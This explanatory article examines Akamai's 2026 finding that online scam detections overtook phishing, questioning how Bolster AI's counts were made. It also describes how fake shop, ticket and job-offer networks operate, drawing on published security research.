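# Akamai's 2026 finding that online scams have overtaken phishing

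## What Akamai reported in October 2026

In late October 2026 the American cybersecurity company Akamai reported that online scams had overtaken phishing that year for the first time in its data, which counts the two separately. An online scam tricks the victim into paying or handing over information directly, through such things as a fake shop, a false investment or a fake job offer. Phishing means impersonating a trusted brand or person to steal passwords, login codes or other data.

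*Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports around 6.4 million online scams from April to June 2026, double the 3.2 million from July to September 2025. These figures count detections, which are items, such as web pages or domains, that a monitoring system has classified as malicious. They don't measure the number of victims or the money lost. A fake shop can count as one detection whether it had no visitors or was used to rob thousands of people.

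### The report and the companies behind it

The report's full title is "AI-Driven Digital Deception: The Fraud and Abuse Report 2026". It is part of a series on attack trends and defences, listed on Akamai's page *State of the Internet Reports*. The previous edition, Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025), defined fraud as "the use of deception for unlawful gain", which is broad enough to cover both scams and phishing. "Abuse" includes activities like opening fake accounts to collect welcome bonuses, so the report also contains a good deal about logins and account registration, even though its headline is about fake shops.

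Akamai (2025) describes itself as a cybersecurity and cloud computing company that "powers and protects business online". When it released the 2025 edition that November, it led with a different warning, that activity by AI bots (automated programs that visit websites) had risen 300% in one year.

The scam and phishing counts come from Akamai's partner Bolster AI, based in Santa Clara, California. In a March 2026 announcement, Bolster AI (2026) called itself a "brand security platform". It looks for sites and accounts that impersonate its clients and works to get them removed. Its press release about the October findings, *Online Scams Surpass Phishing for the First Time, Akamai Report Finds* (2026), is worded a little more carefully than most of the headlines, and says that scams passed phishing "in detected volume", according to Bolster's threat intelligence.

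Akamai and Bolster AI both sell protection against the attacks they counted. On 25 March 2026, Akamai launched Brand Guardian, a product that searches the web, social media, email, app stores and the dark web for brand impersonation (Akamai, 2026). Bolster announced the same day that its technology powers the product. In a post on the partnership, Bolster says that Akamai contributes one of the world's most widely distributed networks, while Bolster provides detection, campaign analysis and takedowns. In a takedown, the host, registrar or platform removes a malicious site or account after a report.

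Akamai's commercial interest does not make its numbers wrong, but it is relevant to how the report frames them. Firms that monitor fraud are well placed to count it, and much of what is known about online crime comes from companies with something to sell. According to Inversor Latam's *Las estafas online alcanzan un récord y superan al phishing tradicional* (2026), Akamai published the report to highlight the growing security risks that AI poses. The emphasis on AI was therefore part of the report's purpose from the start, not a conclusion drawn from the data.

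### The other headline figures

The two quarters in the comparison are nine months apart and fall at different times of year. *De tiendas falsas a empleos inexistentes* (Ramírez, 2026), published in the Mexican magazine Expansión, summarised the finding as a doubling "during 2026", although the starting quarter ended in September 2025. Inversor Latam reports that scams overtook phishing in the first quarter of 2026, one quarter before scam detections reached 6.4 million.

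Muncaster reports that phishing detections rose by 61% over the same period. Scams overtook phishing because they grew even faster, so the finding gives no reason to think that criminals are giving phishing up.

The average lifespan of phishing sites also fell by 54%, from 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 to 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived*. Lifespan here means the time between the first and last activity that the monitoring system observed. The fall could reflect faster replacement by criminals, faster removal by defenders, or both.

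Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* that Akamai rated 26.6% of login attempts as high or critical risk in a 30-day sample spanning July and August 2026. This widely repeated figure covers login attempts rather than fraudulent pages, and the sample dates from after the quarters in the scam comparison. The rating marks a login as a potential threat to investigate, so the figure does not mean that criminals got into a quarter of the accounts.

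### Where a scam ends and phishing begins

Akamai's scam category typically includes fake stores, investment scams, tech support scams and payment fraud, Muncaster writes. Its phishing category consists of attempts to steal credentials, authentication information and data by impersonating a brand. (Credentials are whatever proves to a website that a user is who they claim to be, usually a username and password.)

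Everyday online scams and phishing attacks are easy to tell apart. Someone who sees an advert for running shoes at 70% off, pays on an unfamiliar site and never receives the shoes has fallen for an online scam. By the time the buyer grows suspicious, the criminal already has the money. A phishing attack might start with a text message, apparently from the victim's bank, about a suspicious payment. The link opens a copy of the bank's login page, where the victim enters their password and then the code sent to their phone. The victim hasn't paid anyone yet, and the criminal still has to use the password or sell it. Akamai's *What Is Phishing?*, a general explainer, calls the message that catches the victim's attention the lure, and says that phishing campaigns exploit people's willingness to trust messages that seem to come from a legitimate source.

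Lagonsin makes a similar distinction, saying that scams persuade consumers to transfer money or disclose sensitive information directly, whereas traditional phishing has often harvested credentials for later misuse. But phishing victims also disclose sensitive information, so that part of the definition doesn't separate the two.

A fraudulent site needs a domain and hosting. A domain is the name in a web address, such as example.com, and anyone can rent one by the year from a company called a registrar. Hosting is the service of keeping a site's pages on a computer connected to the internet and sending them to visitors. Because the two are bought separately, one person can point hundreds of domains at a single computer, and all of them will share its numerical IP address. Criminals often pick a look-alike domain, which resembles a real brand's address. Inversor Latam reports that most of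 the malicious domains used to attack company networks in the period imitated brands in high technology, financial services and commerce.

One operation in Akamai's report ran fake shops on more than 1,200 look-alike .shop domains, all at the same IP address. The sites reused the same code and payment-page designs, and Pogorelec writes that the payment pages were meant to harvest card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. Pogorelec calls this a retail scam, and fake stores come first in Akamai's list of scams. But a shop that borrows a retailer's identity to steal card data also fits Akamai's description of phishing almost exactly. The shopper may lose the money paid, the card details, or both, and the web page looks the same in every case.

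Fake job offers are just as hard to classify, because a person or software has to count each page as either an online scam or phishing. Inversor Latam lists fraudulent job offers on social media among the online scams that overtook phishing. Pogorelec, describing the same report, writes that fake hiring content on four major social platforms sent applicants to "phishing forms" that collected their personal details. Fake ticket sites for a major sporting event raise the same problem. They took payments, and some also asked for passport or identity-document details, supposedly to arrange delivery.

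### What Akamai says about AI

The report and the comments on it refer to two kinds of AI. A large language model, or LLM, has learned from enormous amounts of text and can write, translate, converse and produce computer code. ChatGPT is the best-known product that uses one. An AI agent, usually built on an LLM, uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a hotel, comparing prices and making the booking.

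Muncaster quotes Akamai as saying that criminals use AI to generate changeable page templates, produce lures in many languages at scale, and evade detection in ways that depend on who is looking, "drastically lowering costs while bypassing legacy defenses". The first two are plainly tasks for an LLM. The third is a form of cloaking, or showing harmless content to security scanners and the fraudulent page to intended victims. Pogorelec notes that the page shown can depend on the visitor's location and browser information. AI may well make cloaking better, but a few fixed rules are enough to choose a page on that basis.

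Akamai reports that security teams also benefit from AI, which they use to gather evidence and group related sites. It says some investigations that used to take days now take less than an hour.

Akamai's specific claims about AI mostly concern phishing, which ranked second to scams, even though the title puts AI first. In Muncaster's account, AI is one of three drivers of the 61% rise in phishing, along with industrialised infrastructure and reusable phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of web pages and code for setting up a phishing site. AI also helped shorten the lifespan of phishing attacks. Muncaster gives a different reason for the doubling of scams, writing that criminals were looking for more direct ways to make money from victims. Inversor Latam attributes the growth to higher profits.

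Patrick Sullivan, Akamai's chief technology officer for security strategy, said in a statement released with the report that as "autonomous AI agents and synthetic identities redefine how customers interact with brands", criminals are exploiting the same routes for "business logic abuse and zero-click data exfiltration". A synthetic identity is an invented person, often a blend of real and made-up details. Business logic abuse means using a site's normal functions in ways its owner never intended, such as repeatedly claiming a new-customer discount. Zero-click data exfiltration means stealing data without the victim clicking on anything. Akamai had described related threats to online commerce in July 2026: criminals hijacking legitimate AI assistants to misuse the payment details stored in them, and using LLMs to create what it called "Frankenstein" accounts.

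These may be serious problems, but Bolster's count doesn't measure them. Unlike a fake shop, which works only if a person clicks on it and pays, an attack on an assistant that already holds a card number needs no click. Such an attack would add to the 6.4 million only if it also involved a page that Bolster's systems could find and label. Sullivan was describing where Akamai thinks fraud is heading, and her statement doesn't explain why scam detections doubled.

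### Growth, rank and cause

Akamai reported that online scams had grown, that they had overtaken phishing, and that AI was a cause. Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others.

Scam detections doubled, and ordinary noise is unlikely to explain so large a rise. But detections can rise because there are more scam pages or because someone is looking harder for them. Only the first would mean that scams had grown. Losses, police reports and surveys of victims can help show which happened, since they do not depend on what one company's systems scan.

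Whether scams passed phishing depends much more on definitions. If Bolster classified the card-harvesting shops as phishing instead, its scam figure would fall and its phishing figure would rise, even if criminals did nothing differently. Some organisations count phishing as a type of scam, so scams could not overtake phishing in their statistics because the scam total already includes it. The change in rank made the October report news, but it is also the finding that a different classification rule could most easily reverse.

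The claim about AI is the hardest to establish, because a count of malicious pages does not show how criminals made them. Cheap LLMs spread during the same years that fraud grew, which is consistent with AI driving the growth but also with criminals finding that fake shops make more money. Phishing kits and bulk domain purchases both predate ChatGPT, and either can multiply fraudulent sites without an LLM.

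## How the detections are counted and what the totals imply

Whether the reported doubling reflects a real increase in scams depends on how Bolster finds and counts them. The company's public help pages describe the product it sells. They explain how an address enters its system and gets a label, but not how Akamai's report turned those labels into quarterly totals.

### From a web address to a label

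Monitoring companies can't check every page on the web, so they start with new addresses. One source is the zone file, a list of every registered domain with a given ending, such as .com. David Barnett, who writes about brand protection, explains that comparing today's zone file with yesterday's reveals the new registrations, which a monitor can filter for brand names. A second source is the public logs of certificates, the digital documents that websites need for encrypted connections. According to PhishLabs' *Collecting Domain Intelligence*, these logs reveal domains from millions of new certificates a day. The guide also describes checking which look-alike variations of a real address exist.

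Bolster AI says in *Domain monitoring* that it watches registration records and certificates across more than 1,000 domain endings. This works best when the criminal puts the brand's name in the address. A fake shop with an unrelated name has to be found another way, and Bolster's *Web module dashboard and findings* lists a few: Google and Bing searches for a client's keywords, scans by the client's own staff, and what Bolster calls its proprietary intelligence.

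Software then visits the address. According to Bolster AI's guide for programmers, *Phishing and Fraudulent Site Detection API*, a scan saves a screenshot and the page's source code and looks for brand logos. In the guide's example, the scan takes less than three seconds. The software detects a PayPal logo, with a probability of 0.78, on a page whose address is unrelated to PayPal, and labels the page as phishing.

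Each address gets one of twelve labels, including "phish", "likely_phish", "scam", "suspicious", "clean" and several for content such as gambling and illegal streaming. In the guide, the "scam" label covers gift card, survey and tech support scams. This public definition does not match the scam category that doubled in Akamai's report. Akamai's description of that category begins with fake stores and investment scams, and only tech support scams appear in both. Bolster may have widened the label since writing the guide, or the pages in Akamai's report may have been sorted differently, perhaps by the separate page categories that Bolster's software also assigns.

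Labels can change because Bolster keeps rescanning known addresses and may later confirm that a suspicious page is phishing or a scam. A site may also come back after a takedown. Bolster AI's *Dispute API* explains that clients can ask to change a label to "phish", "scam", "suspicious" or "clean" if Bolster has scanned the address in the past 90 days. The total for a quarter may therefore depend partly on when someone calculates it.

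### What counts as one detection

Muncaster and Lagonsin don't say whether Akamai's figures count scan records, addresses or domains. Before handling a dispute, Bolster's software standardizes addresses, so that "example.com" and "http://example.com/" become the same entry, and removes repeats within the request. But Bolster keeps a separate record each time it scans an address, so counting scan records would give a higher total than counting addresses. Counting domains would give a lower total than counting addresses, since a single domain can hold many pages.

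Bolster AI reports in *Phishing Stats and 2026 Outlook* (2026) that it tracked about 11.9 million malicious domains during 2025, or roughly 3 million a quarter. Yet Akamai's report has 3.2 million scam detections from July to September 2025 alone, and phishing, which was apparently still ahead, must have added at least as many. That makes at least 6.4 million detections in one quarter, over twice Bolster's quarterly average for domains. Akamai's report therefore probably doesn't count each malicious domain just once. It may count several pages on the same domain, or count a domain again in every quarter that it stays active. It may also include things that aren't websites, such as job offers on social media.

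The choice of unit can greatly change the total. If the monitor found a home page, a product page and a payment page on each of the 1,200 fake .shop domains that shared an IP address, it could count 3,600 pages, 1,200 domains or one IP address.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Pages | 3,600 |
| Domains | 1,200 |
| IP addresses | 1 |
| Criminal operations | 1 |

A company that wants to block the shops needs the list of all 1,200 domains, because blocking one leaves the rest open, but a police force counting the groups responsible would count only one. If Akamai's unit is the domain, about 5,300 operations of this size would produce all 6.4 million scam detections, and a rise of fewer than 2,700 in the number of such operations would account for the whole increase. The real number of groups could be much higher, as most operations are probably smaller, but it can't be worked out from the total.

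Counting operations is also difficult because unrelated websites often share a hosting company's IP address, and unrelated criminals can buy the same phishing kit. In its post on the partnership with Akamai, Bolster describes linking pages by shared scripts, infrastructure and destinations for stolen passwords. Combining these clues should work better than relying on one, but the count would still be an estimate.

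### When scams moved ahead, and by how much

Inversor Latam says in one sentence that scams overtook phishing in the first quarter and that the total rose to 6.4 million, so both seem to have happened in that quarter. Muncaster's dates put the 6.4 million total in the second quarter. Neither Muncaster nor Lagonsin says when scams overtook phishing, but nothing in their accounts contradicts Inversor Latam's date.

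Muncaster gives no total for phishing, only the 61% rise, but that is enough to limit the size of the lead. If scams first moved ahead in 2026, phishing must have had at least 3.2 million detections in the third quarter of 2025. A 61% rise would bring that minimum to about 5.2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Phishing can't have been higher than 6.4 million that quarter, because scams were ahead by then.

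| Detections (millions) | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Phishing, lowest possible | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Phishing, highest possible | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Scams therefore led phishing by at most about 24%, and possibly by almost nothing. They made up 50% to 55% of the two categories combined, compared with 45% to 50% nine months earlier. Rounding in the published figures could raise the maximum lead to about 28%.

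The calculation assumes that the 61% rise covers the same quarters as the doubling of scams. Muncaster's wording suggests that it does, but the report's figures for the lifespan of phishing sites start one quarter later, so the 61% rise might also start then. In that case, these limits would no longer hold.

Scams overtook phishing in the first quarter of 2026, which narrows the estimate of their lead in the second. If both categories grew at a steady rate, scams rose by about 26% a quarter and phishing by about 17%, so scams gained roughly 7.5% on phishing each quarter. Their second-quarter lead would then be about 7.5% if they had only just moved ahead in the first quarter, or about 16% if they had been only just behind at the end of 2025. Growth is seldom so steady, but a lead of around 10% seems more likely than one of 25%.

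A lead this small is easy to reverse. Even if scams led by 24%, moving one scam detection in ten into the phishing category would put phishing back in first place. If they led by 10%, moving fewer than one in twenty would be enough. Fake shops that collect card details fit both definitions, so they could plausibly account for that many.

Bolster's labels also complicate the comparison, because they include "likely_phish" but no "likely_scam". If Akamai's phishing total leaves out the likely cases, it is lower than it could reasonably be, and there is no matching group of likely scams to add to the scam total. Cortex XSOAR's *CheckPhish*, a guide to connecting Bolster's scanning service to security automation software, groups the labels differently. The default settings it describes count "scam" as a phishing label, along with "phish" and "likely_phish", so scams could never outnumber phishing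 under those settings.

### How the total can rise without more crime

Bolster searches for pages that imitate its clients' brands, so its count depends on who the clients are. When a large retailer signs up, Bolster has a reason to look for fake versions of that retailer's shop, including some that may have been online for months. A new bank client would probably add more phishing pages to the count. A change in the mix of clients could alter the ranking of scams and phishing as well as the total.

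Akamai released its Brand Guardian product just a week before the start of the quarter with 6.4 million scam detections. If the brands it protects feed into the same count, some of that quarter's increase came from monitoring more brands. But if scams overtook phishing in the first quarter, the launch can't explain much of that change, because only a few days of the quarter remained.

New sources of addresses have a similar effect. Some large companies let customers forward suspicious messages to a special mailbox, and Bolster has tested software that analyses them. During the tests, some brands received more than 30,000 messages a month, and Bolster confirmed about 35% as phishing, or around 10,500 a month for a brand receiving 30,000. Many customers will have forwarded the same message, so the number of different web addresses must be much smaller, but a wider rollout would still raise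 the count. Most of the added detections would be phishing, which would narrow the lead that Akamai reported for scams.

Other additions could increase scams' share of the detections. Bolster AI's *8 Best Advanced AI Phishing Scam Detection Platforms for 2026*, which compares the company's product with its rivals, says that Bolster covers more than 18 social networks and 500 app stores. It also says that the company will expand a feature called Bolster Signals to make coordinated scam activity across channels easier to find. Such an expansion would detect scams that Bolster had previously missed, whether or not criminals were running more of them.

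Better scanning also raises the total, even when the number of fraudulent pages stays the same. If a scanner recognises 50 of 100 fraudulent pages and an improvement lets it recognise 80, detections rise by 60%. Bolster acknowledges that cloaking leads its industry to mark some dangerous pages as clean or unknown. In March 2026 it said that it and Akamai were exploring ways to visit pages from more places and to retry when a page came back blank. Bolster described these as plans, and it is unclear whether any affected the count by June.

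The same problem can also make the count too low. If criminals' ability to hide pages improved faster than Bolster's ability to find them, scams grew more than the published figures show. Reducing the total by a fixed amount therefore wouldn't reliably correct it.

Annual totals also depend on how quickly criminals replace their sites. Bolster tracked 11.9 million malicious domains in 2025 but estimates that at most about 378,000 were active at any one time, so most of the annual total is turnover. If each site survives half as long, a group that wants to keep ten online needs twice as many over a year, and a monitor will record twice as many detections even though potential victims still face only ten sites at a time.

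Phishing detections can rise while the number of live sites falls, because the number online at any moment is roughly the rate at which new sites appear multiplied by how long they last. Akamai reports a 61% rise in phishing detections and a 54% fall in average lifespan. Taken at face value, those figures mean that about a quarter fewer phishing sites were online at any one time. The estimate is rough because the two changes start from different quarters and the lifespan figure has biases of its own. It is harder to tell whether the same happened with scams, because the published lifespans cover only phishing.

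Together, scam and phishing detections rose by about 80%. More clients, more sources and better scanning would tend to raise both counts, so they could account for a good part of that increase. They explain why scams overtook phishing only if they raised scam detections more than phishing detections. Counting only the brands and sources that Bolster was already watching in the summer of 2025 would remove much of this uncertainty.

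### Season and earlier records

Akamai compared a summer quarter with a later spring quarter, which adds some uncertainty. Bolster says phishing peaks in the first and last quarters of the year, as well as in June, September and November. The summer quarter includes September and the spring quarter includes June, so the seasonal effects on phishing may partly cancel out.

Different scams peak at different times of year. The fake ticket sites in Akamai's report imitated the official portals of a major sporting event, and Pogorelec links the description to an article about the 2026 football World Cup, which began in June. The tournament could have raised scam detections in the last quarter of the comparison, and it had no equivalent a year earlier. It is unlikely to explain millions of extra detections, but scams may have led phishing by only a few hundred thousand. Comparing April to June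 2026 with the same months of 2025 would control for ordinary seasonal variation, but not for a tournament held every four years.

The main findings of the 2025 edition of Akamai's report concern AI bots and don't include that earlier figure. Akamai's press release measures the bots' activity in billions of requests to websites. Traffic figures like these can't be converted into a number of fake shops, because a request is one visit by a program to a page and many bots have nothing to do with fraud. Akamai's July 2026 report on online commerce also measures traffic. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Akamai warns commerce is top target for AI bot attacks* that automated traffic made up 47.9% of commerce traffic on Akamai's network by the end of 2025.

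The claim that scams overtook phishing "for the first time" rests on Bolster's records. The earliest quarter in the press coverage is the third quarter of 2025. Bolster was tracking malicious sites before then, but if it has separated scams from phishing in the same way only since that summer, the claim covers just four quarters.

### What Akamai and Bolster gain from the count

Brand Guardian grew out of an earlier Akamai product, Brand Protector. Akamai's announcement of the new version describes its AI monitoring but does not mention Bolster. Bolster's announcement identifies its partner only as "a leading global cybersecurity and cloud computing company". Akamai's product page lists Bolster among the platforms that customers might compare with Brand Guardian. Bolster thus supplies Akamai, may compete with it, and is the source of the most widely reported numbers in Akamai's fraud report.

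Akamai's name on the report therefore does not independently confirm Bolster's count. News articles that cite Akamai, Bolster or both all rely on the same data.

The finding also suits what they sell. In March 2026 Bolster's chief executive, Rod Schultz, said that "the fastest-growing attack surface today is the customer", meaning that criminals increasingly go after a company's customers instead of its own computers. A report seven months later that scams aimed at consumers had doubled supports that sales pitch. Commercial interests can influence choices like counting detections instead of criminal operations, or headlining the change in rank when the lead may be small.

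Bolster also has commercial reasons to get the labels right. False alarms waste clients' time, and a mistaken takedown could remove an honest business from the web. Clients see the results for their own brands and can dispute them, so Bolster regularly gets corrections from people who know what their real websites look like. These corrections can catch mislabelled pages, but a retailer can't tell whether the other 6.4 million detections include the same operation a thousand times.

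## How fake shops, ticket sites and job offers take money

Once a criminal group has built one fake shop, it can add a thousand more with little extra work. Akamai's report describes the web addresses and payment pages of one such operation, which used 1,200 .shop domains. Investigators who studied similar networks have worked out how the groups find customers, collect the money and recover from takedowns.

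### Buying domains and waiting

The first expense is the domains. Criminals favour .shop because registration is cheap and the ending suits a retailer, according to Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026). Even at $10 each, 1,200 domains would cost only $12,000.

Pogorelec writes that operators often leave the domains unused for weeks or months, which can help a domain build a clean reputation. Security filters tend to rate a new domain as riskier than one that has existed for months without causing trouble. Criminals can skip the wait by taking over expired domains. The group behind BogusBazaar, a large network of fake shops, preferred expired domains that still had a good reputation with Google, as Marx found in *BogusBazaar* (2024).

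Shoppers see nothing at this stage, and defenders can see the registrations but have little to report while the websites are empty. Before the 2026 football World Cup, the cybersecurity company Group-IB found more than 4,300 domains imitating the website of FIFA, which runs the tournament. Just over 300 were running fraudulent sites, and about 3,800 were parked or dormant. Group-IB thinks criminals were holding the idle ones for the tournament, though some may have belonged to speculators hoping to resell them.

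A suspicious domain name doesn't prove fraud. In a 90-day review, FortiGuard Labs found more than 24,000 new domains containing seasonal shopping terms and classified about 4,400 of them, or 18%, as malicious, according to CyberSec24's *4,400 Malicious Domains Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026).

Dormancy also affects the timing of Akamai's count. If Bolster labels a domain as a scam only once the shop opens, some of the shops it detected in spring 2026 may have used domains that criminals bought the year before.

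### Copying a real shop

Bolster AI's *One Kit, Two Industries* describes six fake shops, three selling boots and three selling sleepwear. All six contained the same 16-character code, which website-building software generates when it assembles a site. Two developers working separately would not end up with the same code, so the shops almost certainly came from a single kit.

The kit copied product pictures and catalogues from real retailers. Bolster concludes that the kit's operator could impersonate another brand by copying that brand's catalogue and changing a settings file. One shop offered sleepwear at $29,700, apparently because someone had set it up to display cents as dollars.

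Apart from the occasional mistake, a shopper sees familiar products, a large discount and a few good reviews. Each of the six shops had exactly three five-star reviews, and the same few first names kept reappearing. Bolster thinks clothing suits this kind of fraud because shoppers are used to discounts of 60–70% and expect to wait one to three weeks for delivery. By the time they start to worry, the shop may be gone. BogusBazaar also sold mainly shoes and clothes, which fits that explanation.

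Criminals often reuse successful designs. Gen, the company behind Norton and Avast, blocked 114.2 million fake-shop attacks in the first half of 2026, and more than 10.1 million of them used a single template (Lagonsin, *Fake shop scams more than double in first half of 2026*, 2026). These figures count blocked attacks on Gen's customers, so they can't be compared directly with Bolster's detections.

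A shared design is weak evidence that a shop is fake, because honest sellers use the same themes. Malwarebytes found more than 20,000 suspected fake shops built with Sellvia, a legitimate platform that supplies ready-made online stores. Hidden traces are more reliable because they remain when scammers change a site's brand. Bolster searched for an error that a scam kit had left in its image addresses and found about 4,900 scan records. All the records it inspected were on one hosting provider's network. Bolster warned that the records included repeat scans of the same domains.

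### Buying visitors

A new shop has no regular customers, so criminals buy adverts. Facebook adverts were the main source of visitors for the largest ticket operation that Group-IB studied, which ran more than 300 domains. They offered tickets for as little as $60 when the official price was in the thousands, and used countdown timers to hurry people along. In one World Cup ticket fraud, the security company CloudSEK traced 60–65% of visits to the Facebook app and another 15% to Instagram. AFP journalists reviewed dozens of Facebook adverts for fake ticket pages, according to ARY News' *Authorities warn of World Cup ticket, merchandise scams*.

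In one of Akamai's cases, a paid social media advert led to a counterfeit app marketplace. Visitors downloaded an app that collected sensitive information and abused the phone permissions they had given it. Unlike a fake shop, which gets only what customers type in, a malicious app can keep collecting data after they have forgotten about it.

Gen counted more than 304 million displays of scam adverts in the EU and the UK in less than a month. This figure doesn't show how many people clicked or paid. Gen, Group-IB and CloudSEK also didn't establish how much the criminals spent on advertising. Advertising could easily be their largest cost, since they pay for every new wave of visitors but can reuse the same shop design for free.

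Group-IB found the same three Meta tracking codes, which advertisers use to measure results, on all 300 or so ticket domains, linking the sites to a common set of advertising accounts. Meta can see who paid for those accounts, which is one reason for the debate over what advertising platforms should be required to do.

Adverts are most clearly important for fake shops and tickets, where the criminal needs people who already want to buy, but they don't dominate every kind of scam. Social media has overtaken email as a primary route for scams in data from the security company Bitdefender, according to Help Net Security's *Scams now operate like real businesses with budgets and targets*. But email was still the most common channel in a consumer survey by F-Secure, another security company, according to Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade*.

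### Hiding the shop from everyone else

Advertising platforms check adverts and the pages they lead to, so criminals running fake shops use cloaking to hide the fraud from the platforms' reviewers and from security scanners. The Cloud Security Alliance explains in an account of one commercial cloaking service that adverts that pass inspection this way can run until victims report them or someone flags the campaign.

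Bolster AI's *Why Your Brand Monitoring Tools Are Missing an Entire Class* describes shops that appeared only to phone users in chosen regions who came through a paid advert. Anyone else saw a dull, half-finished store. Criminals can do this with commercial advertising software. Infoblox and Confiant, two companies that study online threats, tracked the misuse of such software for four months and found about 15,500 domains involved, TechRadar reports.

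A fake shop that uses cloaking to appear only to people who click on an advert loses anyone who types in the address or finds it through a search, so its owner has to keep buying adverts. Cloaking also makes complaints harder to check, because a bank employee who opens the address a victim reported may see nothing wrong. Defenders therefore have to visit the page as a likely victim would.

### At the checkout

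BogusBazaar's operators made money by stealing card details and by charging for goods that usually never arrived, and they sometimes did both to the same customer. In those cases, the first payment page recorded the customer's card details and then displayed an error message that looked like an ordinary technical problem. The customer then moved on to a second, working payment page, which charged the card.

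Newer fake checkouts can also capture the one-time codes that banks send to confirm a payment. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) describes this in DoppelCart, a cluster of copied shops that the German company Nebty identified. While the customer is still at the checkout, the shop sends the card number and code to the criminals, who can then make their own payment before the code expires.

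Other fake shops don't steal card details. The security firm Silent Push investigated a network of fake marketplaces that used genuine payment services, and a shop like that can take the money and send nothing. Bolster didn't test the checkout in its boots and sleepwear case, so it couldn't tell whether customers were losing only the price of an order or their card details too.

Fake ticket sellers offered more ways to pay. Group-IB counted at least five, including card forms, money-transfer apps and a service that turned card payments into cryptocurrency. Some options depended on the victim's country. AARP, an American organisation for older people, warns that people who pay a scammer by transfer app or wire are unlikely to get their money back, while credit cards usually offer better protection.

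Some of the ticket sites Akamai found also collected passport details, which are valuable in themselves. Group-IB found fake betting sites that demanded passport scans and selfies, which criminals then sold to people opening bank accounts under false identities. A ticket buyer can cancel a card in minutes, but replacing a passport takes much longer, and they can't change their date of birth.

Recruitment scams rely on applicants expecting to hand over personal details before anyone pays them. Pogorelec mentions no payment in the campaign that Akamai found on four social platforms, so the scammers probably made any money later, by selling or misusing the information. Other job scams charge applicants for things such as training or equipment.

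### Many shops, one collection system

Akamai's ticket sites sent payment and personal information to the same collection system. If a registrar removed one site, the others could keep supplying it. Investigators have found similar sharing in much larger networks:

| Network | Size | What the shops shared |
|---|---|---|
| BogusBazaar | over 75,000 domains since 2021 | servers and software run by a core team |
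| Sellvia-based shops | over 20,000 domains | 36 IP addresses |
| GorgonAgora | over 4,800 shops | one server receiving card details |
| DoppelCart | 118,787 domains | 27 back-end systems, for 96% of confirmed shops |

*GorgonAgora* (Sansec, 2026) describes a network of fake shops of the same name. Another network, DoppelCart, accounted for 2.72% of the .shop domains that Nebty examined. The two may overlap, since both copy real shops, use .shop domains and capture bank codes in similar ways, so adding their sizes together could count some sites twice.

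Scam sites that share a system may be run by different groups. BogusBazaar worked like a franchise, in which a core team ran the servers and software while other criminals ran most of the shops. CloudSEK found 15 separate operator accounts on the control panel behind the ticket fraud it investigated. The 1,200 .shop domains at one IP address could likewise belong to several criminals renting the same service.

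Removing a fake shop does less damage when it shares its design, hosting and payment arrangements with other shops. Operators who keep these can put up a replacement within hours, according to Pogorelec. BogusBazaar could also replace a blocked payment page without changing the shop that used it. But criminals don't always need to replace shops quickly. More than 105,000 of the DoppelCart shops were still active when ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026) appeared that September.

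The shared parts are also the weak point, because losing one server can cut off thousands of shops. GorgonAgora's operators reduced part of that risk by giving each of about 4,500 later shops its own database, after the first 339 or so had shared one. But every shop still sent its stolen card details to the same server in Moldova.

### What a fake shop earns

BogusBazaar processed more than a million orders, worth about $50 million, in roughly three years. That is about 13 orders and $670 for each of its 75,000 domains. Its income from sales was lower because some payments failed, though the stolen card details also had value. $670 would easily pay for a domain, but it might not pay for much advertising.

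CloudSEK's analysts estimate that a single fake shop takes in much more, between $2,000 and $12,000 before it is removed, according to TechStory. The two figures come from different networks, and BogusBazaar's average includes domains that may never have had a customer. Still, the gap suggests that a few successful shops may bring in most of the money.

Estimates for ticket fraud are even less certain. Group-IB put losses from the premium tickets in its largest case at $71 million to $474 million. It had seen more than 600 people register on one site, assumed that 79 similar sites each attracted as many, and multiplied the resulting 47,400 by ticket prices of $1,500 to $10,000. That range depends on every registered visitor paying the full price, and one site's traffic is weak evidence of traffic on the other 78. Lloyds Bank found an average loss of nearly $300 in World Cup ticket scams,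 The Paypers reports. If all 47,400 people had lost that much, the total would be about $14 million, though premium buyers may well lose more than average. CloudSEK gave no loss estimate for its own case because it had no reliable record of payments.

### Scams that depend on conversation

Criminals running an investment scam may need to keep a victim's trust for weeks, rather than the few minutes a fake shop requires. The victim usually makes a small deposit, watches a false balance grow on a website or app, and adds more. They discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw the money. In a tech support scam, a caller or an alarming on-screen message convinces the victim that something is wrong with their computer. The criminal then charges for an unnecessary repair or persuades the victim to allow remote access to the machine.

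The main expense in phone scams is staff. Bitdefender found that these operations resemble call centres, with scripts, supervisors, shifts and performance tracking. Software that can hold a convincing conversation could therefore save them more money than it saves a fake shop, which already runs with little human attention.

Slower scams also leave defenders less to find on the web. Much of an investment scam happens in private messages and bank transfers, and one website can serve victims who each lose far more than they would on a fake-shop purchase. Gen blocked 20.3 million tech support attacks in the first half of 2026, less than a fifth of its fake-shop figure. Yet investment scams accounted for 19% in F-Secure's *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* (2026), second only to fake invoices at 20%. A count of web pages will tend to give shops more weight than slower scams, even if those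 scams take more money.

### Does direct payment pay better?

Muncaster attributes the growth in scams to criminals looking for more direct income. That makes sense, since someone running a fake shop gets paid at the checkout, while a password thief still has to use or sell the login.

There is good evidence that payment can be immediate and final. Group-IB saw one ticket site use a legitimate payment company to turn a $195 card payment into about $185 of a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and a bank can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Ordinary card payments are riskier for the criminal because banks can return the money. Payment companies can also block the shop, which is why BogusBazaar needed spare payment pages. Bolster says, plausibly but without figures, that customers often don't dispute the loss of a $100 order, let alone go to the police.

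The evidence that scams are more profitable is much weaker. Group-IB found FIFA logins on sale for $5 to $50 each, well below the average loss to a ticket scam of nearly $300. But malware had collected those logins along with everything else on infected computers, so they cost the sellers almost nothing extra. A bank login could also be worth far more than a login for a football website. A fair comparison would need the profit from each method after advertising, wages and failed payments, which none of these investigations provides.

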